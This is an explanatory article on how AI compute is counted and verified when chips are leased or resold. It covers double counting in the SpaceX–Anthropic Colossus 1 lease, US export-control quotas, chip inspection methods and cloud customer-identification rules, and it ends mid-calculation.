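# Double counting and verification of lent or resold compute and model access in AI governance

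## What AI rules count, and what happens when capacity is lent

In AI policy, compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Nearly all of it comes from specialised processors, known as AI chips or GPUs, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. The chips are expensive and only a few firms make them, so governments have come to see compute as a way to control AI. The United States licenses the export of advanced chips. Some lawmakers set requirements for models trained with more than a specified number of operations. Others have proposed that companies renting out computing power should check who their customers are, as banks do.

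Every rule of this sort requires counting something in a chosen unit and attributing it to someone. Much of the difficulty is in deciding whom to attribute it to. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. They rent them, sometimes from companies that are also renting them. The same chips can therefore appear under one company in an accurate list of owners and under another in an accurate list of users.

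### The units

The simplest unit is the chip, which an inspector can identify in person by its serial number. But a bare count treats an old chip the same as a new one that is several times faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, accounts for speed by using total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard AI chip, can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, such as those in one data centre.

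Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 processors equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

TPP and the H100-equivalent both measure capacity, the rate at which chips can perform computations. Other rules count the work done. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses. The amount of work chips do depends on their capacity, how long they run and how fully they are used. Two firms with identical chips can therefore do very different amounts of training, and a firm that owns no chips can do more than either by renting them.

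Other units have little to do with hardware. Accounts and paid seats give customers access to a model on somebody else's machines. A model's weights are a file of learned numbers that anyone with enough hardware can load and run, and each copy works independently. Epoch AI notes that the large cloud companies all host their own services for models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A single model may therefore have several operators.

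People disagree about what AI rules should count. Some would count chips where they are installed, while others would count the capacity that cloud providers supply, the operations in a training run, or the accounts, seats and copies through which people use the finished model. Lending makes each of these harder to count.

### The parties

Up to five kinds of party can be involved with the same chips. The owner holds title to them, the operator runs them, and the lessee rents them. A reseller sells capacity or access that it has itself rented, and the end user uses it. One company can fill several roles at once. Microsoft, for instance, rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Google owns chips, uses some for its own laboratory and rents others to Anthropic. It has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026, according to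 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Even the owner can be hard to identify, because outside investors hold part of some data centres through joint ventures or special-purpose vehicles. Epoch AI attributes ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. SpaceX's stock-market filing disclosed more than $20 billion in lease obligations for AI equipment under agreements with the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. SpaceX treated some of those deals as "failed sale-leaseback" arrangements and booked them as debt. A rule that uses the word "owner" has to specify whether it means the party that holds legal title, the one that carries the asset on its balance sheet or the one that controls it.

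### How a count goes wrong

Lending can spoil a count in four ways.

- A double count enters one unit in two parties' totals, which somebody then adds together. A cloud company declares 10,000 chips and its tenant declares the same 10,000.
- An omission leaves a unit out of every total, because each party takes it to be another's. The cloud company leaves out the chips it has let, and the tenant leaves out chips it does not own.
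- Splitting spreads use over several providers, sites or accounts so that each count stays below a threshold. Where a duty begins at 10,000 chips, a developer rents 4,000 from each of five firms.
- A change of user or use makes a correct count stale. An inspector records in March that a firm runs a chatbot on its chips, and by June a tenant is training a new model on them.

### One lease, counted several ways

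Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's AI company xAI converted it from a former Electrolux building in 2024 and used it for its Grok models. SpaceX has since bought xAI, now called SpaceXAI. On 6 May 2026, SpaceXAI announced in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) that it would give Anthropic, the rival developer of the Claude models, access to the site, which it said holds over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the same number and adds that the agreement covers all of the site's capacity, which is more than 300 megawatts.

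The owner and the lessee have therefore each published a true statement about the same chips. If a regulator asked every AI company how many chips it had and added up the answers, SpaceX could fairly report 220,000 as its property and Anthropic could fairly report the same 220,000 as its capacity, for a total of 440,000. If the form instead asked for chips that a company "owns and uses", both would truthfully report none of these chips, because SpaceX has leased them out and Anthropic does not own them. The total would then omit the whole data centre. A reseller between the two would add another entry to the form, and another chance of either mistake.

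Any single basis gives the right total, provided everybody keeps to it. What changes is the name beside the 220,000.

| Basis of the count | Before the lease | After the lease | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | SpaceX | SpaceX | Who could sell the chips or ship them elsewhere? |
| Operator | SpaceX | SpaceX | Who could admit an inspector or cut off a customer? |
| User | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | Whose models run on the chips? |

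The operator's row is inferred from SpaceX's filing. The passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes describes the contracts as cloud services agreements, which suggests that SpaceX still runs the machines. The end users, one step beyond Anthropic, are the Claude subscribers whom the new capacity is meant to serve. Dividing the chips among them would make no sense, so a regulator interested in them would have to count accounts instead.

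The whole Colossus 1 site passed from one AI developer to another in 2026 with almost no visible change on the ground. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) tracks the site through satellite images, permits and company statements. Its entry for 15 June 2026 records no major change since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. The tenant's identity has to come from the tenant or the landlord, and the analysts assume a handover date of 1 June based on Anthropic's statement that it would have the capacity within the month of May. Cooling equipment is visible from above and helps them estimate capacity. They cut their estimate from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 for part of autumn 2025, after some chillers had left the site.

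The use of the capacity may well have changed too. Anthropic says the capacity will serve its Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, which means running models, while SpaceX says in its filing that it will train its next model, Grok 5, at a second site, Colossus II. These are plans, and the same chips can do either job. According to the filing, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). But either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, so a tenancy on these terms could begin and end between two annual declarations.

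The contracts cover capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus II, but the public filing, as Willison quotes it, does not give the split between them. *SpaceX*, a post on the investor's blog robonomics, infers that Anthropic has about 95,000 chips at Colossus II in addition to all those at Colossus 1. If that is right, a register that covered only Colossus 1 would miss almost a third of the chips Anthropic rents from this provider.

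Published figures differ even for a single site, Colossus 1. Earlier company statements added up to 230,000 GPUs, made up of 200,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation and 30,000 from the newer Blackwell generation. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 200,000 in a tally of Hopper chips. Epoch AI lists 276,000 H100-equivalents, because it counts each Blackwell chip as about two and a half H100s. These figures are compatible, but an official who compared two of them without knowing the units might think they described different sites or that 30,000 chips were missing.

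Counting the operations performed would give yet another result. Epoch estimates that Colossus 1 has a peak rate of 5.46 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, equal to an aggregate TPP of about 4.4 billion. At that rate, it would perform some 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a full day. Real use falls well short of the peak. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, citing The Information, reports that Musk's company used only 11% of its chips' potential before the lease, though it was unclear whether this was due to weak demand or poor utilisation. If Colossus 1 had run at that level, it would have performed closer to 5 × 10²⁴ operations in a day. Leasing out the site also doesn't transfer past work, so the operations that xAI used for Grok remain part of Grok's total.

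Anthropic also splits its compute among suppliers, though there is no sign that it does so to hide its total. Its announcement of the deal lists an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, another with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud and a $50 billion infrastructure programme with the data-centre firm Fluidstack. A supplier that knows only its own contract does not know the customer's total. Outsiders cannot add up the list either, because two entries are in gigawatts and two are in dollars. Anthropic probably uses several suppliers just because it needs the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80 times in early 2026, when the company had planned for ten. But a regulator applying a threshold to each supplier separately could not tell whether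 a customer was hiding its total or was short of chips.

### When the error matters

The harm from double counting depends on how the total is used. It matters when it exhausts a quota or inflates a declared total. Under a national quota of 500,000 chips, for example, entering Colossus 1 twice would make officials think they had 60,000 left to allocate when they had 280,000. A government that wanted to look strong, or to set a high baseline before agreeing to cuts, might welcome the same mistake. Two entries for one site do little damage if the rule only sets a size threshold for each company, because nobody adds the entries together. They may even help, since an official can check one against the other.

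For a safety rule, omitting compute seems a worse error than counting it twice, because an omission can hide a breach and is harder to catch. A company with a ceiling of 100,000 chips could rent 220,000 and appear on no list. Somebody can match the two entries of a double count by address and date, but to find an omission, an official would have to start from outside evidence such as a power permit or a press release. A regulator who tries to prevent double counting by telling tenants not to report is likely to cause omissions.

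### How researchers keep the counts apart

Epoch AI has already had to deal with this problem in estimating compute, and its solution is to keep two sets of figures. For owners, it estimates total chip sales, mainly from the revenue of vendors such as Nvidia, and then divides the chips among the big buyers using company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates. The rest go into a category called "Other". Because the shares come out of one total, no chip should be counted under two owners. When a developer uses a cloud company's chips, Epoch AI counts them under the cloud company.

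The analysts estimate users' compute from the bottom up, one developer at a time. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this is equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, based on the mix of chips Nvidia was selling and the power each draws. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

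A laboratory inside a larger company takes more steps, and Google DeepMind is the clearest comparison of owner with user. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chips take weeks or months to install after delivery, so the analysts count 69% of them as running, or 3.42 million. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. The analysts guess that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, and the arithmetic for DeepMind's share is then

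0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46.

Applying that to the running fleet gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100-equivalents, under a third of what its parent owns. Only part of the 3.4 million gap can be read as lending. On these median figures, about 1.6 million were not yet running, another 0.7 million served Google's other products, and about 1.1 million went to outside cloud customers and to models that DeepMind did not make.

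Counting compute by user instead of by owner changes the results far more than the uncertainty in the estimates does, even though two of the inputs are admitted guesswork and the 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million. OpenAI owns very little hardware and would rank near the bottom of a list of owners. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it is probably the largest user of the five developers covered, though DeepMind is close enough that the order could be reversed. The median estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million, so adding the users to the owners would overstate the world's stock by about 30%.

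Keeping two sets of figures does not settle some cases, such as whether the compute is Anthropic's or Amazon's when Amazon runs Claude for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts. It includes that compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for the machines and books all the revenue. It excludes the compute Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models from OpenAI's total, because OpenAI did not pay for the machines and booked only a fifth of the revenue before 2026. This choice may change either developer's total by 10 to 25%. It is defensible for a research estimate, but in a regulation it would let two companies in much the same position report different totals because their contracts divide the money differently.

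Air Street Press uses a simpler method. It counts GPUs under their owner or operator, adds nothing for tenants, and puts the capacity that developers have contracted for in a separate chart measured in gigawatts. That chart lists 26 gigawatts for OpenAI, many times what it was using at the end of 2025, because most of the capacity does not exist yet. The different units also make it unlikely that anyone will add the two charts together.

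The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts compute by where the machines are rather than by who owns or uses them. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* uses the cloud region as its unit, meaning a location from which a provider offers its services. Researchers check the public websites and customer interfaces of nine large providers, which together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud, and record which types of AI chip each region offers. A 2023 pilot covered six providers and identified 187 regions in 39 economies, with 101 of those regions in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD members had public cloud compute fit for training advanced systems, and four more had compute suited only to running them.

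Leasing a building does not change its location, so lending distorts this count less than the others. The count is also cheap, and anyone can repeat it. But it shows only where a type of chip is on offer, not how many there are. It also excludes private clusters, so it would miss a site like Colossus 1, which is leased whole to one customer. Nor does a chip's location show who is using it from abroad. Epoch AI's total for China has a related gap, because it counts chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds under the cloud companies instead. Neither count was designed to answer the legal question of how far US export controls reach such remote use.

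## The case for counting chips where they stand

US export controls start from the chip, and there is a good argument for other AI rules to do the same. A chip is in one building at a time, it draws power, and somebody had to ship it there. A government can ask a small number of manufacturers how many advanced chips exist. Each of these chips has a serial number and a unique cryptographic key, which it can use to sign a message that proves its identity, a process called attestation. A training run or a customer account provides an inspector with much less evidence.

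The number of chips also limits every other count. Ten thousand H100s can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations a second, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ over ninety days. If a developer claimed to have trained a model on those chips in that time with 10²⁷ operations, either the claim would be false or the developer would have used more chips. A cloud company cannot supply more capacity at one moment than its machines have, however much it has sold, and hardware limits how many copies of a model can run at once. The limit is reliable for the work done in one building or one country, but not for the work done by a company that rents chips.

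Counting chips is easiest at the factory and gets harder with each sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some Nvidia chips go directly to buyers, some go through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others pass through a few large distributors that supply many more small resellers around the world. They consider it infeasible to follow every chip's paperwork through that network, and a smuggler can forge the paperwork anyway. The alternative is to count the chips again where they end up.

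### Quotas measured in chips

The most ambitious attempt to govern AI by counting chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule divided countries into tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS would presume approval for exports to the closest allies, but its decisions on exports to the middle tier would depend on whether the country had used up its quota. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set that quota at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 for a government that signed an agreement with the United States on export controls and security.

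BIS measured its quotas in total processing performance (TPP). The basic quota for a middle-tier country was 50,000 H100s, or about 790 million TPP. Colossus 1, at roughly 4.4 billion TPP, holds more than five times that amount. Companies that passed a security review could become "validated end users" with their own allowances, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that their chips would no longer count against the host country's quota. Once a company gained that status, officials therefore had to count its later purchases against its own allowance instead of the country's quota.

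Small buyers had a separate exemption. Under BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), an exporter could send a customer up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. That is equivalent to 1,699 H100s, consistent with the White House's description of "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs" (National Law Review, 2026). Because the limit applied to each customer, a buyer could try to get around it by splitting its purchases among several companies. Thirty companies that each took the full amount would together receive nearly 51,000 H100s in a year, more than a country's basic quota. BIS would have to know who owned the companies to notice if one buyer controlled all thirty.

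The drafters had partly considered lending. The exemption let some recipients headquartered in listed allied countries count their chips against the allowance of a different company that would operate them. This avoids a double count because the chips move from one company's total to the other's. But the operator need not be the firm that rents the chips. BIS also acknowledged that separate parties might own a data centre, guard it, own the machines inside and have access to them. It wanted the owner of the machines to apply for validated status, and to name the other parties if the owner could not vouch for everything itself.

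The quotas were never tested in practice. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the new administration was dropping the rule. Commerce told its officials not to enforce it, though it left the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress.

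BIS formally removed the Diffusion Rule through a new rule released on 16 November 2026 and scheduled for publication three days later, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In the new rule, BIS writes that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Diffusion Rule is therefore evidence of how a government would design a chip quota, but not of whether officials could have kept accurate totals.

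### A limit on chips for China

A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 uses a relative limit and sets conditions on remote access. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS previously presumed it would refuse licences to export these chips to China and Macau. It now reviews applications case by case, provided the exporter can make a series of certifications listed in the Federal Register (2026).

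One certification caps the aggregate TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at 50% of the aggregate TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from its first commercial shipment to the application date. Every chip of a given model has the same TPP, so in practice the cap allows one chip for China and Macau for every two shipped for use in the United States.

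This cap can also fail through double counting. Suppose American customers have received a million units of a chip and Chinese customers 400,000, which leaves room for 100,000 more to China. If two distributors apply in the same week, each could truthfully show that its own order of 100,000 fits, but together they would bring the Chinese total to 600,000. BIS sees every application and can prevent this by keeping the running total itself. The American side of the ratio is harder to police because it consists of past shipments. Each chip shipped to an American buyer raises the Chinese limit by half a chip, even if the buyer later resells it abroad.

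The conditions on remote access are about who uses the chips. An exporter must describe to BIS the checks the Chinese recipient will use to keep military users and other barred parties from logging in. It must also list any customers the recipient intends to rent computing capacity to that are in China, Russia or any of six other named places, or have a parent company there. A recipient that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

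BIS has thus already added a count of tenants to a rule about hardware. But the list is made before the chips arrive, so it names the customers a data centre expects to have, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of chips from each shipment, but only to confirm their technical specifications, and it has no way to test the list of tenants.

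### How to check that the chips are there

In the on-site inspections that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the company first sends in its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its delivery logs. Inspectors then visit the site, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, and compare them with the company's inventory and BIS's figures. They photograph the equipment and report any discrepancy.

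BIS's side of that comparison is currently weak, because its files show how many chips exporters have sent over the years, not how many are at a site today. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres with validated status must keep them and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS extend this duty to others.

Inspectors can catch large-scale diversion by checking a random sample of chips. If a tenth of the chips are missing, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only one in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to about a quarter, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a genuine chip and that nobody has brought in the missing chips from another site for the inspection.

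A criminal case in New York bears on that first assumption. In 2026 a federal indictment charged three men linked to Super Micro, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the charges, the defendants had already sent the real equipment to China and staged non-working replica servers in its place, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. When the site was inspected, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from its local law firm.

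These are allegations, and the researchers cite only the indictment, with no verdict or guilty plea, so the case doesn't yet prove that anyone deceived an inspector in this way. However the trial ends, the weakness exists because stickers are easy to copy. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to verify the credentials of everyone present, look for tampered labels and check that the machines run. Better still, an inspector could use the serial number as a first screen and then, with the chip switched on, verify its identity using its cryptographic key.

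Inspectors can do some of this by video, using fixed cameras or directing an employee to carry one through the building. Video saves travel, but it gives a forger another way to deceive them, since software can now generate fake footage in real time. Inspectors can make this harder by asking for something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

A cheaper idea is to send chips to inspectors. BIS would build a register of chip serial numbers and owners, then draw some numbers at random. The owner of each chip drawn would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chip against the register and send it back. A smuggler would have to find the chip in another country, remove it from its server and bring it back across a border before the deadline.

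Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on honest owners would be small. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. Random returns would add a little to that work, and BIS could lend a spare while a chip was away. Embassies would face a larger burden because they would need secure storage and people who can spot a chip with another chip's serial number, so the researchers suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The deadline also gives less protection where the smuggling route is short. A chip in southern China is only a few hours' flight from Singapore, so the protection there would depend largely on how long it took to locate the chip and get it through customs.

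Signal delay can be used to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs it with its own key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometres away by fibre. If the server is in Singapore, such a reply shows that the chip is not in China, but it cannot show whether the chip is in the declared Malaysian data centre or the one next door.

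A fast reply can show that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply proves little, because anyone can make a chip seem farther away by sending its replies on a detour. If the inspector assumes the speed of ordinary internet traffic, a fast private line can make a distant chip seem nearer than it is, though no line can beat the speed of light. Anyone who takes over the server can falsify the measurement. The method also works only when a chip is installed and online, so it can't locate one that disappears between the port and the data centre.

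Verifying the location of chips would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have tried a rudimentary version on H100s. Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

Avellar and Grunewald rate each of the methods for checking location:

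| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return of named chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
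| Signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. They imagined three kinds of opponent: a well-funded organisation with links to a state, a company that buys through shell firms, and a broker set up to divert chips. "High" means that a method would be difficult for any of the three to evade. Yet nobody has used random returns or signal delay to enforce export controls, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly set out to defeat on-site inspection. The table is a reasonable guide to what BIS should try first, but it can't be used to estimate what share of smuggled chips a method would find.

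The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would oblige the Commerce Secretary to require location verification on the advanced AI chips that American companies export. It leaves the technique open, so signal delay would be one way to comply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in September, record no later vote and treat the bill as still under consideration. Committee approval does not bind Nvidia or its customers, and the bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

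### The right place and the wrong tenant

Even for chips that a company buys, location is only part of the legal test. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence to receive an H200 there. If it received one without a licence, an inspector who checked only that the chip was in Malaysia would miss the breach, but a register of owners could reveal it.

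Renting also goes undetected in the register of owners. Suppose a Malaysian company declares 8,000 H200s at a site near Kuala Lumpur and has 8,000 there. Inspectors find every serial number they look for. A chip that BIS names on Monday reaches the embassy on Tuesday, and the replies to the server in Singapore arrive on time. Meanwhile, a Chinese company that could not have bought one of these chips without a licence is renting all of them to train a model. The register and the checks are all correct, but their results would be the same with or without this tenant.

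Renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad seems to have become a business. The National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but apparently they could rent time on them in a neighbouring country until BIS acted against larger arrangements in its November 2026 rule. The article adds that smugglers probably took some of the imported chips into China. Inspections and measurements of signal delay could help find the smuggled chips, but they would show the rented chips to be where their owners had said.

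A country quota does not solve the problem, because it counts each chip in the country where it stands. A tenant could rent 20,000 chips in each of five countries, 100,000 in all, with every country well below a limit of 50,000. If all five governments sent their figures to Washington, the total would be correct but would not show that the chips had one user.

Supporters of chip counts can accept all this and reply that no other count can be checked without a register of chips. A cloud company's report on its customers is a good example. Avellar and Grunewald give the calculation that it would make for each one:

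compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

An auditor can compare the result with the company's bills. But if the company has 10,000 chips and declares only 6,000, the bills for those 6,000 may be accurate and still leave out the customers using the other 4,000. A register showing that 10,000 chips were delivered to the company would reveal the missing 4,000. A developer's account of its training run has the same weakness, because the auditor can't tell whether the logs are complete without knowing which machines the developer could have used.

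The reply is persuasive for thousands of chips in an ordinary building, but less so for the largest sites. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 needed no serial numbers, so a rough check on a giant data centre is possible without a register. A few thousand chips in a rented hall would be much harder to find that way, and a customer trying to avoid notice could rent several such halls.

Building the register would also be slow. BIS does not have one that could support random returns, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would help it track chips after their first sale. Some host countries may collect part of the information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A register could also list each chip's tenant, but inspectors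 cannot identify the tenant by examining the chip, so officials would depend on the company that rents out the capacity for that entry.

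## The case for counting what cloud providers supply

A company that rents out chips needs some information about each customer for billing, and it knows which machines it has assigned to that customer and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should use this knowledge. They want cloud providers to protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers declare and, in some cases, enforce the rules. Other industries already do similar work for governments. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some, and banks record transactions and act to stop illicit ones.

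The plan is attractive because it involves few companies. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place. Most developers rent them, and only a few providers can supply that many. A regulator could work through those providers, and each provider could ignore all but its largest customers. A provider can also cut off a customer in the middle of a contract, which a chip exporter can't do after a sale.

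### What a provider already knows

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect most of the information a regulator would need, because they use it for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
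|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Hardware requested and hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | The kind and amount of work | Yes, but probably with a loss of performance |
| Activity inside each chip | The same, more precisely | Yes, but probably with a loss of performance |
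| Code and training data | Which model, trained on what | Providers don't normally see it |

Only the last row requires access to confidential material. Suppose a developer says it is training several small models, which the law lets it do without notifying the government, instead of one large one. The provider can compare that statement with the hours and traffic it has recorded and report any mismatch to the regulator. It could also refuse to release a large cluster until the developer proved it had notified the government. But it couldn't confirm that the developer had left a certain dataset out of the training or had run a safety test.

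Identifying the type of job from such records is harder than adding up hours. Researchers trained software on data from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT, and it could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that in such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than a commercial cloud would offer. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

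A count by customer depends most on the identity records, which are the easiest to fake. When a developer owns its data centres, no outside provider keeps records either. A count of what providers rent to customers would omit all the compute that Google DeepMind gets from its parent. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover internal use too. They recognise that a company reporting on itself has a motive to report falsely, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections.

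### The rule that Commerce proposed

The United States got as far as drafting part of this scheme. On 29 January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule for American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the remote rental of computing capacity. The rule drew on two executive orders, issued in January 2021 and October 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, 2024). The first, Executive Order 13984, required Commerce to propose rules under which providers would verify the identity of foreigners who open or hold accounts. The second, Executive Order 14110 on AI, added the training of large models to what the rules should cover.

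Each provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program, with procedures for collecting, verifying and keeping foreign customers' details. According to Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), the same duty would have applied to foreign resellers of American providers' services. Otherwise, a customer could have avoided the identity check by buying through a reseller abroad.

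Providers would also have had to tell Commerce about any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues put the threshold for such a model at 10²⁶ operations. The duty would have applied when the provider had "knowledge". According to Gibson Dunn, this would include awareness of a high probability and could be inferred from wilful blindness. A provider that rented 40,000 linked chips to one foreign laboratory for three months would have had trouble claiming ignorance, but the claim would have been much more believable if it had rented them to a reseller with dozens of customers.

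Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes the proposal's enforcement provisions, "special measures" that would restrict malicious actors' access to American cloud services. Commerce could apply them to one account or a whole foreign jurisdiction, but only after a pattern of malicious use, so it could not have stopped a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later. The rule also left out American customers. The 2023 order required American developers to report their own large training runs, but nobody was responsible for checking those reports against a provider's records.

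Commerce seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. The rule rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025. The other, Executive Order 13984, seems to remain in force. A March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register extended the national emergency behind these orders, and it marks Executive Order 14110 as revoked but not Executive Order 13984. Commerce could therefore probably still issue the part on customer identification.

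It had not done so by the middle of 2026. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described cloud access as unregulated. Congress was then debating a bill that would let BIS require providers to verify their buyers and end users. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government. CNAS thought providers probably collected some of this information anyway, particularly about large customers. BIS's rule on remote access came in November and covers some of the larger arrangements.

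### From chip-hours to operations

A regulator can't learn from identity checks how much compute a customer has used. To measure this, Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits. They have in mind a possible future rule that would let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it limited the operations it supplied to customers outside the United States. Twice a year, the company would use its allocation logs and bills to calculate the operations in each customer's jobs and add them up. It would then check the total against the chip-hours it had billed and send the results to BIS or an accredited auditor. To limit intrusion, the audit could cover only large customers in high-risk countries.

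Suppose that a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak rate is about 989 trillion operations a second, half its 8-bit rate. If the chips average 40% of that peak, the customer's total is

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

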